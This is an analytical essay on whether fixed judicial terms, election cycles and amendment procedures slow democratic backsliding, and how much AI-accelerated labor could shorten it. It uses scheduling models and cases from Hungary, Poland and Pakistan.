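# Do fixed institutional calendars limit how fast a democracy can be eroded?

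## How elected governments dismantle checks, and why the pace matters

Democratic erosion, also called democratic backsliding by political scientists, is the step-by-step weakening of elections, courts, legislatures and civil liberties by an elected government. The standard examples are Hungary under Viktor Orbán and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, where the process lasted more than a decade. Some of that time went on work, such as drafting laws and finding loyal officials. Some may have been spent waiting for a date set by the rules, such as the end of a judge's term or the next election. An institutional calendar is any rule that fixes when a political step may happen. Because artificial intelligence can speed up the work without changing these dates, how far such calendars slow an elected leader down has become a practical question.

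*Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021), a study of sixteen countries, describes the usual course of erosion, in which a leader wins executive office and gains control of the legislature. Legislative control matters a great deal because a compliant legislature can rewrite the laws that govern the courts, confirm the leader's appointees and restrict the press. Later figures fit this account. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) lists 22 countries where democracy declined substantially. In all but Brazil and Ukraine, the governing party held an absolute majority of seats at some point. In 13 other countries, voters elected leaders with similar leanings but democracy did not erode, and in 10 of those the government never had such a majority.

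Sources disagree somewhat about what erodes first. According to *How Autocratization Unfolds*, decline generally starts with the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive, then reaches the media and civil society, and comes to elections last. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, say freedom of expression often declines first. The order matters for calendars because judges and legislators hold their seats for fixed terms, but a government that wants to pressure a newspaper seldom has to wait for a set date.

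Most of the steps elected governments take to dismantle checks are lawful, and most have a respectable defense. A lower retirement age for judges, a new media regulator and a redrawn electoral map all have ordinary uses. None of them ends democracy alone, but together they can leave an opposition with little chance of winning.

### Erosion and seizure of power

Huq and Ginsburg (2018), in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, distinguish two ways a democracy can fail. Authoritarian reversion is a rapid and near-complete collapse, most often through a military coup or the use of emergency powers, as in Thailand in May 2014, when the army suspended the constitution. Constitutional retrogression is their term for erosion. It consists of incremental changes, each perhaps innocuous on its own, that happen roughly in lockstep and do substantial damage to all three of competitive elections,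 rights of speech and association, and the rule of law.

Huq and Ginsburg's definition of retrogression excludes some large expansions of executive power. During the New Deal of the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt tried to pack the Supreme Court and broke the unwritten rule that presidents serve no more than two terms. Huq and Ginsburg do not count the New Deal as retrogression, because the government neither blocked its rivals from competing nor notably curtailed speech. Retrogression typically ends in a hybrid regime that keeps some democratic elements, and only rarely in full authoritarian rule.

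A seizure of power is a decisive act after which no lawful means remain to remove the ruler. A successful coup is one example, but an elected incumbent can also seize power, for example by canceling an election or ignoring its result. Erosion can make this easier. An incumbent who cancels an election in a healthy democracy can expect judges to annul the order, officials to disobey it, legislators to cut off money and newspapers to report all of this. Once loyalists hold those posts, the incumbent faces far less resistance.

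The evidence for this sequence is suggestive. In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2023) compared the dates of coups since 1946 with the dates of democratic decline. They found no association between coups and the start of a decline; coups typically came toward the end. More than a third of the declines that ended in democratic breakdown included at least one coup. This pattern supports the general idea that weakened democracies are easier to seize, but it does not show that incumbents benefit from that weakness. A coup may be aimed at the incumbent who did the eroding, and a deep crisis could cause both the decline and the coup.

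### How long past episodes lasted

Most figures on duration come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, whose Liberal Democracy Index scores each country from 0 to 1 for every year. Nord, Altman and colleagues explain that the index has an electoral part, which covers the quality of elections and the freedoms of expression, media and association, and a liberal part, which covers civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. According to WeSIS's *Liberal democracy index*, an entry in a research database, the liberal part is the mean of three scores, for equality before the law and individual liberty (14 indicators), judicial constraints on the executive (5) and legislative constraints (4).

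Many of V-Dem's indicators rest on expert judgment because the facts that matter are often not visible in a statute. The law shows whether a legislature has the right to investigate the executive, for example, but it takes someone who knows the country to judge whether the legislature really does so. V-Dem typically gathers ratings from five experts for each country and year, then uses a statistical model to combine them and estimate how uncertain the result is. The scores are of limited use for studying timing because they record only the year in which experts thought a check had weakened, not when the rules first allowed the government to weaken it.

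V-Dem uses the electoral part of the index to date episodes of decline. An episode begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score recovers by a set amount or after five years without further decline. V-Dem chose five years because that is the typical length of an electoral cycle, according to the codebook for its *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) dataset v2.0* (2020). A government that paused for four years until the next election would therefore still be in the same episode, and the pause would count toward the episode's length.

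In the current wave of democratic declines, a fall as deep as that of the United States under the second Trump presidency has typically taken about a decade, according to Nord, Altman and colleagues. Hungary lost 0.451 points on the Liberal Democracy Index between 2009 and 2025, and Serbia lost 0.313 over the same years. India lost 0.309 between 2008 and 2025. All three countries lost roughly 0.02 to 0.03 points a year. Mexico fell slightly faster, losing 0.207 in the six years after 2019.

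Kaufman compares two lists of cases, one compiled with Stephan Haggard and the other by the political scientist Susan Stokes. Subtracting the first year of each episode from the last gives a median of eight years on Stokes's list and six to seven on Kaufman and Haggard's. Episodes on Stokes's list range from three years in Ukraine to sixteen in Benin and Nicaragua. These durations are uncertain, however. Hungary's episode lasts six years on one list and thirteen on the other, and Poland's lasts one year or seven. Many of the end dates also fall within the same few years, which suggests that they mark the end of the data rather than the end of the erosion.

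When coups are included, most declines are short. Walz (2023), in *Disruption or Erosion?*, identified 94 episodes of decline in democracies since 1900, of which 69 lasted five years or less. More than half of the fast collapses have happened since 1989. Still, elected incumbents rather than soldiers have been responsible for more than two thirds of contemporary episodes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), and contemporary declines have generally been slower than earlier ones. Erosion led by an elected government has usually taken five to fifteen years.

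The length of a decline matters because it gives opponents time. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) studied 98 cases since 1900 in which a decline led to a recovery. On average, the recovery began about five years after the decline did. In Zambia, the ruling party had been restricting assembly and expression for years, but an opposition that had organized largely underground won the 2021 general election. If the ruling party had needed only two years to make itself unbeatable, that election might not have been worth contesting.

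Of the 44 recoveries that started from a democracy, 39 passed through a spell of autocracy first, so if extra time helped, it usually helped democracy return after failing rather than avoid failure. The average also does not prove that the extra years caused the recoveries. A faster assault might have provoked a faster response.

### Four kinds of calendar

Fixed judicial terms can slow a new government's efforts to control a court. In an imaginary republic, the constitutional court has nine judges who serve staggered nine-year terms, with three leaving every three years. A new government needs five seats for a majority, so it has to wait for two rounds of departures. That takes between three and six years, depending on when the government took office.

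The republic elects its legislature every four years. Amending the constitution requires a two-thirds majority, which a government with 55 percent of the seats cannot normally reach before the next election. The legislature must also approve the same text twice, with a general election between the votes. If the government wins two thirds of the seats in year four, it can hold the first vote at once, but the second has to wait until after the election in year eight. The legislature also sits for only part of the year, so a bill that misses the spring session waits until the autumn.

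People who write constitutions build in such delays for several reasons. Staggered terms keep the winners of one election from choosing all the judges who will rule on their conduct. Requiring a second vote on an amendment after an election lets the public first vote out the legislators who proposed it, and tests whether support for the change lasts. Fixed sessions give notice of what is coming. These delays depend on a majority accepting limits on its own power, a principle that Haggard and Kaufman, following the political theorist Jon Elster, consider central to constitutionalism.

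Regular elections also set a date by which the government must face the voters. For an incumbent who wants to erode democracy, the next election may be the first chance to win the seats needed for a constitutional amendment, but it may also be a deadline if the incumbent expects to lose.

### Three explanations and the claim under test

The imaginary republic's eight years match the median on Stokes's list, but the match provides no evidence because eight years can pass for different reasons. A government may need waiting time, until the rules allow the next step, and working time, to draft laws, vet candidates, fight lawsuits and staff offices.

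The remaining explanation is that moving fast is politically dangerous, because it may alarm voters, judges and the government's own allies while they can still stop it. Haggard and Kaufman argue that small and legally ambiguous steps disorient the public, which often fails to see what is happening until it is too late to respond. An incumbent who believed this would go slowly even if no scheduled date or unfinished work stood in the way.

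If fixed dates set the pace of erosion, AI could do little to speed it up, which is the claim under test. Suppose a bill to reorganize the courts takes three months to draft but cannot come to a vote for a year. Using software to draft it in an afternoon would not bring the vote forward. If labor set the pace, AI could save a good deal of time. If fear of resistance set it, the time saved would depend on whether AI made resistance weaker or easier to foresee.

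The claim also assumes that incumbents keep to the calendar. They may instead bypass it, getting the result early by changing, reinterpreting or ignoring the rule. A government that adds four seats to the nine-member court and fills them itself has much less need to wait for judges to leave. Fixed dates provide less protection the more easily governments can bypass them.

No study appears to have tested directly whether fixed institutional calendars limit the speed of erosion, for instance by comparing how fast similar governments moved under long and short judicial terms. Walz comes closest, having tried cut-offs from one to ten years to separate fast declines from slow ones. Five years produced the most uniform groups, although speed still varied widely within each. He suggests that leaders plan around the next election, with some changing the rules so abruptly that no fair election can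 remove them in time, and others moving so gradually that opponents find it hard to mobilize.

Walz did not compare the calendars of different countries, so he has interpreted the pattern but not tested his interpretation. His episodes also come from V-Dem's dataset, whose coding rules already include the five-year electoral cycle, so the method could have produced some of the pattern. If his interpretation is right, a fixed election date leads some leaders to dismantle checks faster.

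Kaufman considers one calendar, presidential term limits, and calls it only a blunt instrument for explaining why some leaders were checked and others were not. The case for or against the claim that fixed calendars limit the speed of erosion therefore has to draw on constitutional law, histories of particular governments, data on democratic decline and research on what AI can do, which are literatures that seldom refer to one another.

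## How to tell waiting time from working time

Treating erosion as a project made of steps helps separate waiting time from working time. Some steps cannot begin until others end. Each step takes work, and many also have a legal date, the first day the rules allow the step.

A step ends on its legal date or when its labor is finished, whichever is later. The labor can start only once any steps it depends on are complete. In symbols, F = max(D, S + L), where F is the end of the step, D is its legal date, S is when the last step it depends on ends, and L is the time its labor takes. Suppose a government needs six months to find and vet new judges. The step takes three years if the seats fall vacant in three years, but six months if they fall vacant in two months.

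### The critical path

In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) described a method for scheduling such projects, which they had developed for the chemical company DuPont. They drew each job as an arrow and calculated the earliest time it could start, which is when all the jobs it depends on are finished. They counted waits as jobs too, so waiting for materials to arrive or for funds to be authorized got its own arrow.

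The critical path is the chain of jobs that sets the length of the project. If any job on it runs a week late, the project ends a week late. Other jobs have float, which means they can run late by some amount without moving the end date.

Most jobs have float. When Kelley and Walker's team planned the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, about 10 percent of the jobs were critical. Of 156 deliveries, seven were critical, and the company's usual schedulers had missed three of those. The team calculated that the plant could be ready two months early at no extra cost, and two months earlier still for 1 percent more in variable direct costs, because the company would have to speed up only a few jobs.

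The same reasoning applies to a government. Suppose the government of the imaginary republic wants an electoral law that the present constitutional court would strike down. It first needs a friendly majority on the court, and the seats it needs fall vacant in month 36. The legislature holds one short session a year, starting in months 2, 14, 26 and 38. After the law passes, the government has to staff new election offices.

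| Step | Depends on | Labor (months) | Legal date (month) | Ends (month) | Ends if labor is ten times faster (month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose new judges | Nothing | 6 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Draft the electoral law | Nothing | 9 | None | 9 | 0.9 |
| Pass the law | New judges, draft | Negligible | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Staff the election offices | Passed law | 10 | None | 48 | 39 |

The labor adds up to 25 months, but 15 of those pass while the government is waiting for seats on the court anyway. Making all the labor ten times faster saves nine months, all from staffing the offices, the only labor on the critical path. Faster drafting saves nothing, because the draft is already finished more than two years before it can be used. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang 2026), a paper on AI in chip design, describes the same effect in engineering, where a faster tool may save no time if its output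 was already finished before a mandatory review.

A bypass changes which jobs are critical. Suppose the government uses the session in month 2 to add seats to the court, and fills them by month 6. The draft of the electoral law now holds up the project. It isn't ready until month 9, so it has to wait for the session in month 14, and the offices are staffed by month 24. If labor were ten times faster, the judges and the draft would both be ready for the session in month 2, and the project would end in month 3. Faster labor saves 21 months here, compared with nine when the government kept to the calendar.

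The labor alone can't account for all of those 21 months, because part of the saving comes from catching an earlier session. When a legal date recurs, as legislative sessions and elections do, a government that is slightly late may have to wait a whole cycle, and working a little faster can avoid that wait. There is no such gain with a single fixed date, such as the end of one judge's term.

### Amdahl's law and an eight-year example

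When waiting and work strictly alternate, so that nobody can work ahead, a simple formula called Amdahl's law gives the time saved. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors brings diminishing returns because part of the work has to run in sequence. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75 percent of its time in one function. Making that function infinitely fast would make the program at most four times faster.

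For a government, let T be the total time and w the share of it spent waiting. Labor then takes (1 − w)T. If labor becomes s times faster and the waiting stays the same, the new total is

wT + (1 − w)T/s.

Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speedup, 1/(w + (1 − w)/s). As s grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks toward zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/w. If half of a project's time is waiting, better tools can never make it more than twice as fast.

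Suppose erosion takes eight years, six spent waiting and two spent working. If AI made the work ten times faster (an invented figure), the work would take 0.2 years and the total would fall to 6.2 years. Even if the work were instant, the six years of waiting would remain. If the government found a bypass that removed four years of waiting, the total would fall to four years without AI and 2.2 years with it.

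The bypass alone saves four years, more than twice the 1.8 years that AI alone saves. AI still saves 1.8 years after the bypass, but that is almost half of the remaining four years, compared with less than a quarter of the original eight. AI therefore makes a larger proportional difference to a government that has already got round the calendar.

The result changes if officials can do the labor during the wait. The two years of labor then fit inside the six years of waiting, so the project takes six years with or without AI. If the wait is cut to two years, the project takes two years, and AI still saves no time because the labor just fits within the wait. AI shortens the project only when the wait is shorter than the two years of labor. With no wait, the project takes two years without AI and about ten weeks with it.

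| Waiting left (years) | Labor after the wait, no AI | Labor after the wait, with AI | Labor during the wait, no AI | Labor during the wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 6.2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

Real cases probably lie between these extremes. A government can draft a law years ahead, but it cannot train officials to apply the law until the text is final. The example also leaves out the work of arranging the bypass and any resistance it provokes.

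Other fields have waits that AI cannot shorten directly. Liang (2026) points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a model of AI-assisted work, that clinical trials would still take years even if AI designed a perfect drug in seconds. But some waits can be replaced. In the discussion printed with the 1959 paper, Kelley mentioned that a builder can pour ordinary concrete, which takes a long time to set and cure, or quick-setting concrete, with nothing in between. Extra workers would not make ordinary concrete cure faster. A bypass is like quick-setting concrete because it replaces the wait instead of speeding up the work around it.

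Amdahl's law also assumes that the project stays the same size. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) argues that this is unrealistic, because people who get a faster computer usually take on a bigger problem and let it run for about as long as before. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson and his colleagues ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors and achieved speedups of more than 1,000. For programs with the same sequential share, 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

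An incumbent could respond to cheaper labor in the same way. During a six-year wait for seats on a court, the government might prepare more bills, investigate more opponents and fight more lawsuits than it could have before. It would not control the court any sooner, but it might have weakened more other checks by then. A study that measured only the length of the episode would not detect this additional erosion.

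### The slack test

Outsiders rarely see a government's plans, so they cannot observe w directly, but they can often find out when the rules first allowed a step and when the government took it. The time between the two is the slack. If a government replaces a judge on the day the judge's term ends, the calendar was probably binding, meaning the government would have acted sooner if the rules had let it. If the government leaves the seat empty for two years, labor or politics is the more likely reason for the delay.

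There are many dates to test. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Posner and Gersen (2007) describe legal restrictions on the timing of legislation and regulation as ubiquitous, though legal scholars have paid them little attention.

Chance is a poor explanation for a very short gap. A government that picked a random day in a four-year term to take a step would act in the first week only about once in 200 tries. Near-zero slack is therefore good evidence that the date influenced the timing, but it is weaker evidence that the date delayed the government, for three reasons.

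Incumbents prepare before the date on which they are allowed to act. Suppose two governments each fill a set of court seats on the first permitted day, three years after taking office. One finished its preparations in two months and then waited. The other needed the full three years to find judges who were both loyal and qualified. Both have zero slack, but an earlier date would have helped only the first government. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know when each finished preparing, perhaps from dated drafts, lists of candidates or the later testimony of officials. Even this evidence could mislead, because people who know they have three years often use all of that time when they could have finished sooner.

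Incumbents also choose which rules to follow. A government with a supermajority that waits for a judge to retire might have been able to lower the retirement age instead, so its zero slack doesn't show that the calendar could have stopped it from acting sooner. Governments that bypass a date are harder to place on the scale, because a step taken before its legal date has negative slack and a step taken informally may have no legal date. A researcher who counted only steps with a clear date would mostly be studying governments that obey dates, and would overestimate how much calendars slow erosion.

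The choice between formal and informal routes may depend on politics. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a mathematical model by William Howell and Stephane Wolton in which an incumbent can expand power in two ways. Formal reform is burdensome, but it is permanent and nobody can block it. Informal expansion carries no such burden, but opponents such as a court may block it. In the model, incumbents who expect to gain from expanding their power prefer the informal route when voters put little weight on policy. If real incumbents behave like this, the share of steps that have a legal date will vary between countries for reasons unrelated to the calendar.

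Finally, incumbents may delay for electoral reasons. Grillo and colleagues describe a model in which voters cannot tell whether the incumbent is a secret autocrat or only has strong views on policy. Voters accept reforms up to a certain size, which is smaller if they think secret autocrats are common. In one outcome, both types of incumbent propose the largest reform that voters will tolerate. Such an incumbent would not take some permitted steps, and an outside observer could not tell this delay from one caused by a shortage of lawyers. In another model, the incumbent builds an electoral advantage over several periods, although no legal date requires that pace. These models show that politics alone could produce slow erosion, but they don't show how often it does.

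Electoral motives can also produce zero slack. A government may act on its first day in office because the next election is then furthest away.

Comparing countries would avoid some of these problems. Suppose similar governments all want to replace the same kind of judge, but the judges' terms end in year one in some countries and in year four in others. If every government acted as soon as the law allowed, the term dates would best explain the three-year difference, because the early group would have needed no more than a year to do the work. If they all acted around year four, the dates would explain little. But it is difficult to find governments similar enough to compare.

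### What dated event data could show

A researcher who wanted to try this on many countries could start with the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED). Its publisher, the Democratic Erosion Consortium, is a collaboration between universities whose students write country case studies. The consortium's *DEED v7 Dataset Release* (2025) lists 23,421 events from 156 countries between 2000 and 2023 in the current version. Its *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook v.7* (2025) gives slightly lower figures, 22,507 events and 152 countries.

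DEED sorts events into precursors of erosion, symptoms of it, resistance to it, and events that destabilize autocracies. It also records who was responsible for each event and whom it targeted. Coders take the events from the student case studies and from annual reports by Freedom House, which monitors political rights and civil liberties.

The current version gives the month and year of an event, with a start and an end if it lasted longer. The earlier *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook v.5* (Democratic Erosion Consortium, 2021) has a field only for the year. In one of its examples, Poland's governing party, Civic Platform, passed a law in 2015 that let it replace judges whose terms ended that year, so that the incoming government could not choose their successors. The dispute is about whether the old majority acted too early, and the year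 alone cannot help to settle that.

With monthly dates, a researcher could at least put events in order and measure the gaps between them. The codebook counts verbal attacks on the courts as precursors and counts structural changes, such as adding seats, as symptoms. The time between an attack and a structural change would roughly indicate how long governments take to move from threats to action. By adding the dates of elections and judges' departures, the researcher could also check whether structural changes cluster in the months just after them.

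The consortium's web page, *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED)*, presents questions about the order of events as one of the dataset's uses. Explaining the gaps between events would be harder, because DEED does not record when the rules first allowed a step or when preparation began. It therefore cannot be used on its own to calculate slack or to separate waiting time from working time. Its monthly dates are also too coarse to show whether a government acted on the first permitted day or three weeks later.

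A quiet stretch in the data is especially hard to interpret. The government may have been waiting for a date, drafting laws in private or avoiding trouble before an election. It may also have done something that neither a student nor Freedom House recorded. The number of recorded events depends heavily on the sources, and it roughly quadrupled between versions 6 and 7 after coders added the Freedom House reports. If a government never took a step it could have taken, the data contain no event for that step, so any analysis based only on events would miss the longest delays.

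The data also stop in 2023, although the consortium plans to add 2024 and 2025. For now, a researcher would have to add the missing dates by hand for a small number of steps and countries. Legal dates are easier to find because terms of office and amendment procedures are usually public. The start of preparation is harder to find because a government planning to take over a court has good reason to hide its plans.

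## Judicial terms: how long a court takes to change hands

Judges who can strike down laws can block many of the other steps of erosion. The number of seats on a court and the length of each term provide an estimate of how long a new government would have to wait for a majority on the court.

### The ordinary pace

Suppose a court has n seats with terms of L years, evenly staggered, so that one term ends every L/n years. A government that needs k more seats for a majority, and fills every vacancy with a friendly judge, waits about

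kL/n years.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which rules on whether laws are constitutional, has 15 judges with nine-year terms, so a seat falls vacant about every seven months. A government with no friendly judges needs to fill eight seats for a majority, which takes 8 × 9/15 = 4.8 years, or 4.2 if it takes office just before a vacancy. Polish parliaments last four years, so in either case the government would have to win a second election to get that majority.

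Justices of the US Supreme Court have no fixed terms and leave when they retire or die. The political scientist Robert Dahl calculated in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) that a new justice had joined the court about every 22 months. At that rate, filling five seats would take about nine years, which is longer than two presidential terms. The pace has since slowed. Sixteen justices joined between January 1972 and June 2022, or one every 38 months, so filling five seats would take almost 16 years. These are averages, and justices can time their retirement so that a president they like chooses their successor.

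| Court | Seats | Term (years) | Needed for a majority | Wait from zero (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's Constitutional Tribunal | 15 | 9 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Hungary's Constitutional Court before its enlargement in 2011 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 4.9 |
| Hungary's Constitutional Court, 2012 to mid-2026 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6.4 |
| US Supreme Court, at Dahl's rate | 9 | Life | 5 | 9.2 |

Most governments start with some friendly judges already on the court. These judges reduce k, but how much time they save depends on when their terms end. Suppose three of the 15 Polish judges are friendly. If their terms end last, the government needs only the first five vacancies and waits three years. If their terms end first, the first three vacancies only replace friendly judges with other friendly judges, and the wait is still 4.8 years. If the terms end in random order, the wait averages 3.7 years.

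In practice, judges' terms are seldom evenly staggered. When a government fills many seats at once, those seats fall vacant together one full term later. Counting seats is also a rough measure of control, because judges sometimes rule against the party that chose them.

### Ways round the wait

*Designing Resistance* (Bisarya and Rogers 2023), a report for the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, describes a common sequence. A government first weakens a court, for example by narrowing its jurisdiction or forcing out older judges. It then fills the court with judges it has chosen and restores the court's powers, so that the court can approve the government's policies and attack its opponents. The report lists eleven countries where governments have used parts of this sequence, including Bolivia, Ecuador, Hungary, Poland, Türkiye and Venezuela.

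The simplest way to bypass the wait is to add seats. Adding m seats raises the number needed for a majority by about m/2, but the government fills all m at once, so it needs about m/2 fewer departures. On the imaginary republic's court of nine, four new seats raise the majority from five to seven. The government fills those four and then waits for three departures instead of five. To get a majority immediately, a government with f friendly judges on a court of n needs n − 2f + 1 new seats. On a court of nine, it needs ten new seats if no judges are friendly, but only four if three are.

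Whether a government can change the size of a court depends on where the number of seats is written down. An ordinary law sets the size of the US Supreme Court, so Congress and the president could change it without amending the constitution. Poland's constitution fixes the Constitutional Tribunal at 15 judges, so a government without the votes to amend it has to find another way to gain control of the court.

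Lowering the retirement age often takes only an ordinary law, and it is harder to attack as a purge because the new age applies to everyone. But it removes the oldest judges, some of whom may be friendly to the government, rather than the most hostile ones. It also does little to change a court whose members are mostly in their fifties.

A government can also end the terms of specific judges or offices early. This is the quickest method and the hardest to disguise, and it usually takes a constitutional amendment or a legislature willing to dismiss judges without proper grounds, as El Salvador's did in 2021.

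Refusing to seat a judge takes much less power. Where an appointment is complete only after an oath or a signature, one official can hold it up by doing nothing. But this leaves the seat empty, so it speeds up a takeover of the court only if the government can then fill the seat with its own choice.

Changing who appoints judges doesn't create vacancies any sooner, but it can matter more than any of these. The formula holds only if the government fills every vacancy alone. If the opposition has real influence over each choice, the government may never get a majority of loyal judges. Once the government removes that influence, it can fill every vacancy with a loyal judge.

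### Hungary from 2010

Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used most of these methods after it won a two-thirds majority in 2010, which allowed it to amend the constitution alone. It began with the nomination rules. Until then, a committee in which every parliamentary group had a seat nominated the constitutional judges, so a nominee generally needed a compromise, according to Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026), an article in a Hungarian daily. From 2010 Fidesz held two thirds of the committee as well, and only judges it had nominated joined the court. (The small opposition party LMP did support four of them in 2016.)

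Fidesz also barred the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws, which reduced the court's power without changing its membership. Then it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, effective September 2011. Under the formula, the old court would have had a vacancy about every ten months, and filling a majority of six seats would have taken 4.9 years. The enlargement raised the majority to eight but gave Fidesz four seats at once, so it needed only four departures, which would take 3.3 years. In practice, judges chosen by Fidesz made up a majority by the spring of 2013, just under three years after Orbán took office.

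The new nomination rules probably contributed more to the one-party majority than the new seats did. The seats brought that majority about a year and a half sooner, but under the old committee it might not have come at all.

A 2011 Fidesz reform cut the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62. Its purpose, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), was to force out senior judges. Senior judges usually run the courts, so the change let the government replace much of the judiciary's leadership. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, found the lower age unlawful in November 2012, but by then judges had been leaving for most of a year and successors held many of their posts.

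Fidesz shortened judges' careers where it wanted vacancies, but it lengthened them on the Constitutional Court, where it already had judges it wanted. Human Rights Watch recounts that the government lifted that court's age limit of 70 in 2013 so that five judges it favored could stay. Fidesz also raised constitutional judges' terms from nine years to twelve.

### Poland from 2015

The Law and Justice party (PiS) won Poland's parliamentary election in October 2015 without the majority needed to amend the constitution. It could not add seats to the Constitutional Tribunal or shorten its judges' terms, so it fought over seats that were falling vacant anyway.

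Three judges' terms ended in early November 2015, before the new parliament first sat, and two more ended in December. Shortly before the election, the outgoing majority had used the law described earlier to fill all five seats. President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, refused to swear in any of the five judges. In early December the new majority elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore them in. The Tribunal ruled that the old parliament had been entitled to fill the three November seats but not the two December ones, which meant both sides had tried to fill seats they had no right to fill.

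By this formula, the three disputed seats halved the time PiS needed to gain a majority, from about 3.6 years of vacancies to 1.8. It needed six more seats if it held only the two December seats, but three more if it held all five.

Even then, the Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, would not let the three disputed judges hear cases, and his term ran until 19 December 2016. In the meantime, the government refused to publish some of the Tribunal's rulings, which kept them from taking formal effect. Two days after Rzepliński's term ended, Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska, one of the new majority's judges, as president, and she admitted the three. This is a clear example of near-zero slack, because PiS had its replacement ready and the date of Rzepliński's departure set the timing.

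The Supreme Court, which hears final appeals in ordinary cases, was harder to take over. A law that took effect in April 2018 cut its retirement age from 70 to 65 and gave sitting judges over 65 until early July to leave, unless the president let them stay. It covered more than a third of the court, including its First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year term under the constitution ran to the end of April 2020. Gersdorf kept coming to work. In October 2018 the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the law while it considered the case, and within weeks the Polish parliament voted to reinstate the judges. The EU court gave its final judgment against the law in June 2019. Gersdorf served until her term ended, and Duda then chose her successor.

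The EU court ruled against both countries' retirement laws, but it protected the Polish judges far better, largely because it acted sooner. It issued an interim order in Poland's case less than four months after the judges had to leave. In Hungary's case it issued no interim order, and its ruling came after ten months of forced retirements. Bypassing judges' terms works best if the government can fill the empty posts before a court intervenes.

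| Target | Ordinary wait | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary's Constitutional Court, from 2010 | 4.9 years for a majority | Just under 3 years |
| Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, from 2015 | 4.8 years for a majority, or 3.6 after the two December seats | About 13 months until an ally led it |
| First President of Poland's Supreme Court, from July 2018 | 22 months to the end of the term | 22 months |

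In the two successful cases, the bypasses saved between two and four years, a large part of the ordinary wait. Neither government got its result at once, however, and both still depended on some judges leaving on schedule. Both finished within a single parliamentary term, which they probably would not have done by waiting. Bisarya and Rogers observe that erosion often happens this quickly, so the next election already takes place on unequal terms.

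### A retirement date that caused haste

Fixed retirement dates can also make governments hurry. In Pakistan, the most senior judge of the Supreme Court used to become chief justice automatically when the incumbent retired. Chief Justice Qazi Faez Isa was due to retire on 25 October 2024. Next in line was Mansoor Ali Shah, who would have held the post for about three years and whom the government was widely thought to distrust.

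Parliament passed the 26th Amendment in an overnight sitting on 20 and 21 October. It set a three-year term for the chief justice and let a parliamentary committee choose one from the three most senior judges. Within two days the committee chose Yahya Afridi, the third in seniority, who took office on 26 October.

The government could have sought this amendment earlier. It needed two thirds of both houses and spent weeks collecting the votes, and it's hard to say how much of the delay came from the work involved and how much from bargaining. But the retirement date explains why the vote took place that week. After 25 October the government would have had to remove a sitting chief justice, which is much harder than passing over a prospective one. A fixed retirement date protects the office only if the rule for filling it also stays the same.

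### Do formal protections hold?

These few dramatic cases don't show how well tenure rules work in general. James Melton and Tom Ginsburg's *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014) statistically compared constitutional protections, such as long tenure, protected salaries and limits on removal, with measures of how independent judges were in practice. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges, in combination, were linked to greater independence, while long tenure alone made no clear difference.

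That result fits Hungary well. Fidesz first changed how constitutional judges were selected, and long terms then protected the ones it chose. The result also fits the general point that a fixed term gives little protection if the holder can be dismissed early, as members of several US agencies have been since 2025.

Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt found in *Judicial Independence in the EU* (2020) that, across EU members, the public saw judges as *less* independent in countries with stronger formal protections. It seems unlikely that the protections caused this. Countries with a history of political interference may adopt more protections because they need them, while countries with trusted courts do without them. In their study of the United States, Huq and Ginsburg try to avoid a related problem by examining only long-established rules, since antidemocratic governments may have written the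 newer ones.

Neither statistical study measured how long a takeover took. A tenure rule could delay a takeover by three years and still look useless in data that record only whether judges ended up independent. The evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that long terms alone keep a court independent, but little indication of how long they delay a takeover.

### Why long terms also slow repair

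The same turnover formula applies to capturing a court and to undoing the capture. Once a party has filled every seat, its appointees keep their majority for about kL/n years after it loses office. For Hungary's court, with 15 seats, twelve-year terms and a majority of eight, that is about 6.4 years.

Fidesz lost power in April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won a two-thirds majority of its own. Many heads of institutions still had years left to serve. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) calls these long terms one of the pillars of the Orbán system. One constitutional judge, Csaba Hende, had sat in parliament from 2002 until he joined the court in 2025. His term was originally due to end in 2037, according to *Nem csak négyen kényszerülnek távozni az Alkotmánybíróságból* (Domány, 2026). Bisarya and Rogers call a related tactic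 "harpooning", in which a party uses a supermajority to make changes and then makes them very hard to reverse.

Magyar first asked the office-holders to resign by the end of May. Népszava's *Fékek, ellensúlyok és hármas alá* (2026) reports that none of them did. On 22 June the government published a 17th Amendment to the constitution, and parliament adopted it on 13 July. The amendment restored the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges and cut new terms from twelve years to nine.

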